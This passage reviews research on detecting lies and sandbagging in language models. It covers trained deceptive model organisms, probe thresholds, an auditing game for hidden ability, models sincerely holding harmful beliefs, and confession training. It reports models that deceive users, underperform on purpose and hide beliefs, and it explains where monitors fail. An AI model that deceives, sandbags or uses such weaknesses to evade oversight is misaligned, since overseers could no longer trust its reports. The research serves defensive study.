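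The second part of the study used model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a known bad behaviour in order to test detectors. It can be hard to tell whether such a model is lying. One trained to say that the sky is green might now believe it, or might repeat it with no belief either way. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

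They therefore trained 13 models of their own from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Some held a hidden belief that the user was a woman, and some that the user was a man. Others invented citations on AI safety or deliberately did badly at mathematics in English. The researchers asked each model about its hidden behaviour and about behaviours it didn't have. The table shows median results for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning.

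| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The judge did best on the trained liars, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

The researchers trained every probe and classifier afresh for each model organism, so the drop doesn't come from using old probes on a new model. Part of it comes from the thresholds, which they set so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. A detector that flags 1% of honest answers and only 5% of lies has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, even if it ranks most lies above most honest answers. The two probes had the same median AUROC on trained lies, so the new probe's lead probably comes more from where its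 threshold fell than from better ranking. An overseer could reset the threshold, but would need examples of known lies from the same model.

The new Did-You-Lie probe seems to handle this style of lie better without fine-tuning. When the researchers only told an ordinary Qwen model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, compared with 0.50 for the Apollo probe and 0.51 for the unrelated questions. The probe's drop on the trained versions therefore looks like an effect of fine-tuning.

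An earlier result also had to be corrected because of how its threshold was set. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that the Apollo probe caught at least 96% of lies with false alarms on 1% of ordinary responses. The probe scores a response by averaging the scores of its tokens, but Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the threshold from individual token scores. When they set it from the averages instead, the detection rate on a set of role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%, although the probe was the same and still ranked the responses in the same order.

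### Why verified beliefs favour the judge

To be confident that a model organism was lying, the researchers kept only responses in which its written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. For example, the model might reason that the user is a woman, then tell her it doesn't know her gender. The judge reads the same reasoning, so this filter can raise its score. Suppose a model lies 100 times and its reasoning reveals the belief in 60 of those cases. A judge that can recognize only openly stated beliefs would catch all 60 lies that pass the filter, but only 60% of the full 100. The filter doesn't raise the other detectors' scores in this way.

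The judge's score of 0.82 therefore applies to models that think aloud about what they are hiding. When the researchers told models to lie, they also didn't tell them to keep their reasoning from revealing the lie, and a more capable model might be better at doing that.

Cooney and colleagues checked whether the beliefs also appeared outside the questions used in training. For example, they asked the models with a belief about gender to translate sentences into French, where some word endings depend on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. On tests like this, the belief showed up in the answer or the reasoning 60% of the time for one base model and 78% for the other. The models that underperformed at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems. These results make it more likely that the beliefs were real, but they don't remove the judge's advantage.

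Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a way of detecting the lie, so a test set of proven lies leaves out any that nobody knows how to prove. Better experiments can reduce this circularity but probably not eliminate it. The researchers conclude that current detectors may be useful to an auditor who also has other evidence. The detectors can't support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has a certain goal".

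Probes can also look better than they are when a test compares two separately trained models. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on right answers and another on wrong ones. Probes told the copies apart almost perfectly, but fine-tuning of any kind left a trace that a probe could detect with an AUROC of about 0.99 or more. Further tests suggested that this trace was largely separate from the one the wrong answers left. Even so, the AUROC fell to near chance when Zolfaghari reworded the questions. Zolfaghari does not claim that the models trained on wrong answers still knew the right ones.

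### An audit for hidden ability

Researchers call it sandbagging when a model underperforms on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and a second team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The second team had 160 hours of working time to read transcripts, try different prompts and probe the models' hidden states.

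The researchers classified only one model correctly, a sandbagger that their deception probes had pointed to. Transcripts and prompting had not helped them identify either sandbagger. The probes did not lead them to the second one, which they missed, and also raised false alarms on harmless models. The researchers wrongly accused all three harmless models, some of which had odd habits that looked suspicious.

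The auditors struggled to know when to believe a probe because its scores were hard to interpret, they had no reliable baseline for normal scores, and they couldn't validate the probe on the models they were auditing. Calibration with graded answers solves this problem for ordinary errors, but auditors looking for sandbagging can't do the same because they can't get a few hundred confirmed examples from the suspect model.

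In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct example of a test task restored the sandbaggers' full performance on that task, which exposed the sandbagger the auditors had missed. But some harmless models improved too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on other tasks didn't reliably help.

That may be good enough for an overseer who wants to know what a model can do. The overseer can train the model briefly on the test task and measure its performance afterwards, without deciding whether it had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now, but caution that their sandbaggers may have been unusually easy to restore because the other team had trained them directly to underperform. A model that sandbags in pursuit of a goal might resist. The study was too small to estimate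 error rates for any of the methods, with one team of auditors and ten models, including those in an easier practice round.

### Models that believe what they say

A deception probe looks for a conflict between what a model believes and what it says, so there is no conflict to find if the model sincerely believes something false or harmful. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two models to respond with hostility to questions about losing weight. The two models behaved almost identically, but the second one's reasoning described the hostility as good for the user.

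On Mistral 7B, one probe flagged the first model 96% to 100% of the time, depending on the layers it read. It flagged the second model 21% to 67% of the time and the original, harmless model 33% to 83% of the time, so it couldn't distinguish between those two. It also raised too many false alarms on the harmless model to be of much use to an overseer without changes.

Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can beat chance if the rule for when a model misbehaves is as hard to predict as a cryptographic function. It is a hypothesis that ordinary training could produce such a rule, and the rule in this experiment, "be hostile about weight", is far easier to predict. Regardless of this proof, whether a model is honest is a separate question from whether its behaviour is acceptable, and in this experiment anyone could have judged the behaviour by reading the replies.

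Self-reports have the same limit. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions wrongly when a prompt contained an irrelevant cue, such as a morning timestamp. Two of these models reported an average belief of 0.84 and 0.87 in their false answers. For one of the two, belief, commitment and token probabilities all had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56, so none of them helped separate its false answers from its right ones, whether the model had come to believe the false answers or was only reciting them.

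### Training models to confess

If a model does know that it has lied, developers can try to train it to say so. One method, self-report fine-tuning, uses short conversations about factual questions. *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, by Chaurasia, Tan and Li, explains that the model lies in half of these conversations and then learns to admit the lie when asked, or to confirm that it told the truth. The hope is that a model trained to admit small factual errors will also admit to hidden aims. The original version used only 770 examples. As a side effect, the model makes more factual mistakes on some kinds of question. OpenAI's confession training, from December 2025, also tries to teach models to report their own deceptive behaviour.

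Anthropic researchers compared several such methods on a varied set of dishonest model organisms, in a project listed on the company's *Alignment Science Blog* in November 2025. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, fine-tuning for honesty raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65%.

Simply asking a model whether its own statement was true detected lies with an AUROC of 0.82. The best method, asking a version of the model fine-tuned for honesty, reached 0.88. Truth probes did worse than both. This is a good result for self-report, although the models' training may not have done much to discourage honest answers to this particular question.

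A follow-up from August 2026, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, was less encouraging. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues asked models a question neutrally, then again under pressure, for instance with a threat or a role to play. If the second answer contradicted the first, they treated it as a possible lie. This assumes that the neutral answer reveals a stable belief, which is more plausible for larger models, whose answers about their beliefs were more consistent in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), the source of some of the questions. Even so, when GPT-5 reviewed the possible lies with full information, about a quarter of the labels changed.

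The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. On the kinds of lie included in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it was 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie were almost useless for detecting sandbagging. The fine-tuned models seem to have learned the surface features of each kind of lie, much as a correctness probe can learn features specific to one dataset.

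Larger models did well without fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked whether it had lied. Models of every size did better when asked whether "the assistant" in a transcript had lied than when asked about themselves. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may stay in character when questioned, or may have no access to the real cause of its answer. The answer format may also have contributed, because models gave a score from 1 to 100 in response to the third-person prompts but chose between two letters in response to the direct ones. If the advantage is real, it is a reason to use a separate model as the judge, since any model can be given the transcript.

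Confessions can also be false. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, with no special training, about four hidden behaviours it didn't have. It confessed to them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, while two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. If one model in 100 had such a behaviour and an overseer asked each model one question, a 20% false confession rate would produce about 20 false confessions for every true one, even if the model with the behaviour always confessed. Many earlier experiments on lie detection used model organisms built from Llama 3.3 70B.

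### What a check of accuracy would have caught

None of these experiments on language models tested an ordinary external layer alongside the lie detectors, but their designs show much of what one would have caught. In the trivia tests, each model knew the right answers, so its lies were wrong answers. An overseer with an answer key would have caught them without checking what the model believed.

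A strong outside model could probably have spotted many of the wrong answers too. GPT-5.5 Pro could presumably answer most of the trivia questions, yet it scored only 0.53 as a lie detector on Llama 3.3 70B. Without Llama's reasoning, it could identify wrong answers but had little evidence of whether Llama had lied or made a mistake. An overseer needs that distinction to decide whether to keep using the model, but not to decide whether to accept the answer.

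An overseer has no answer key for a question such as "Do you know whether I'm a man or a woman?", but can test the model's behaviour rather than rely on its denial. Looking up a few references would expose the model that invents citations. Giving the same mathematics problems in English and Spanish would expose the one that underperforms only in English. These checks don't require access to hidden states or a theory of what the model believes, but the overseer must already suspect the right behaviour.

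In the sandbagging audit, the measured accuracy was misleading because the sandbaggers were trained to show low accuracy. A calibrator fitted on a sandbagger's answers would have correctly predicted that many of them were wrong. That prediction would protect someone who might rely on the answers, but it would falsely reassure someone using the test to decide whether the model is capable of anything dangerous.

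Accuracy checks work least well when false answers are rare. The models that responded to an irrelevant cue were right at least 90% of the time without it and at most 60% of the time with it. Suppose the cue appears in 1% of cases and an overseer grades 300 at random. About three will contain the cue, and perhaps one or two of those will be wrong, among up to 30 ordinary errors. The overseer would not notice the pattern unless they happened to sort the cases by the cue. A confidence signal would normally help the overseer choose which answers to grade first, but for the model with AUROCs near 0.5, it would have been no better than choosing at random.
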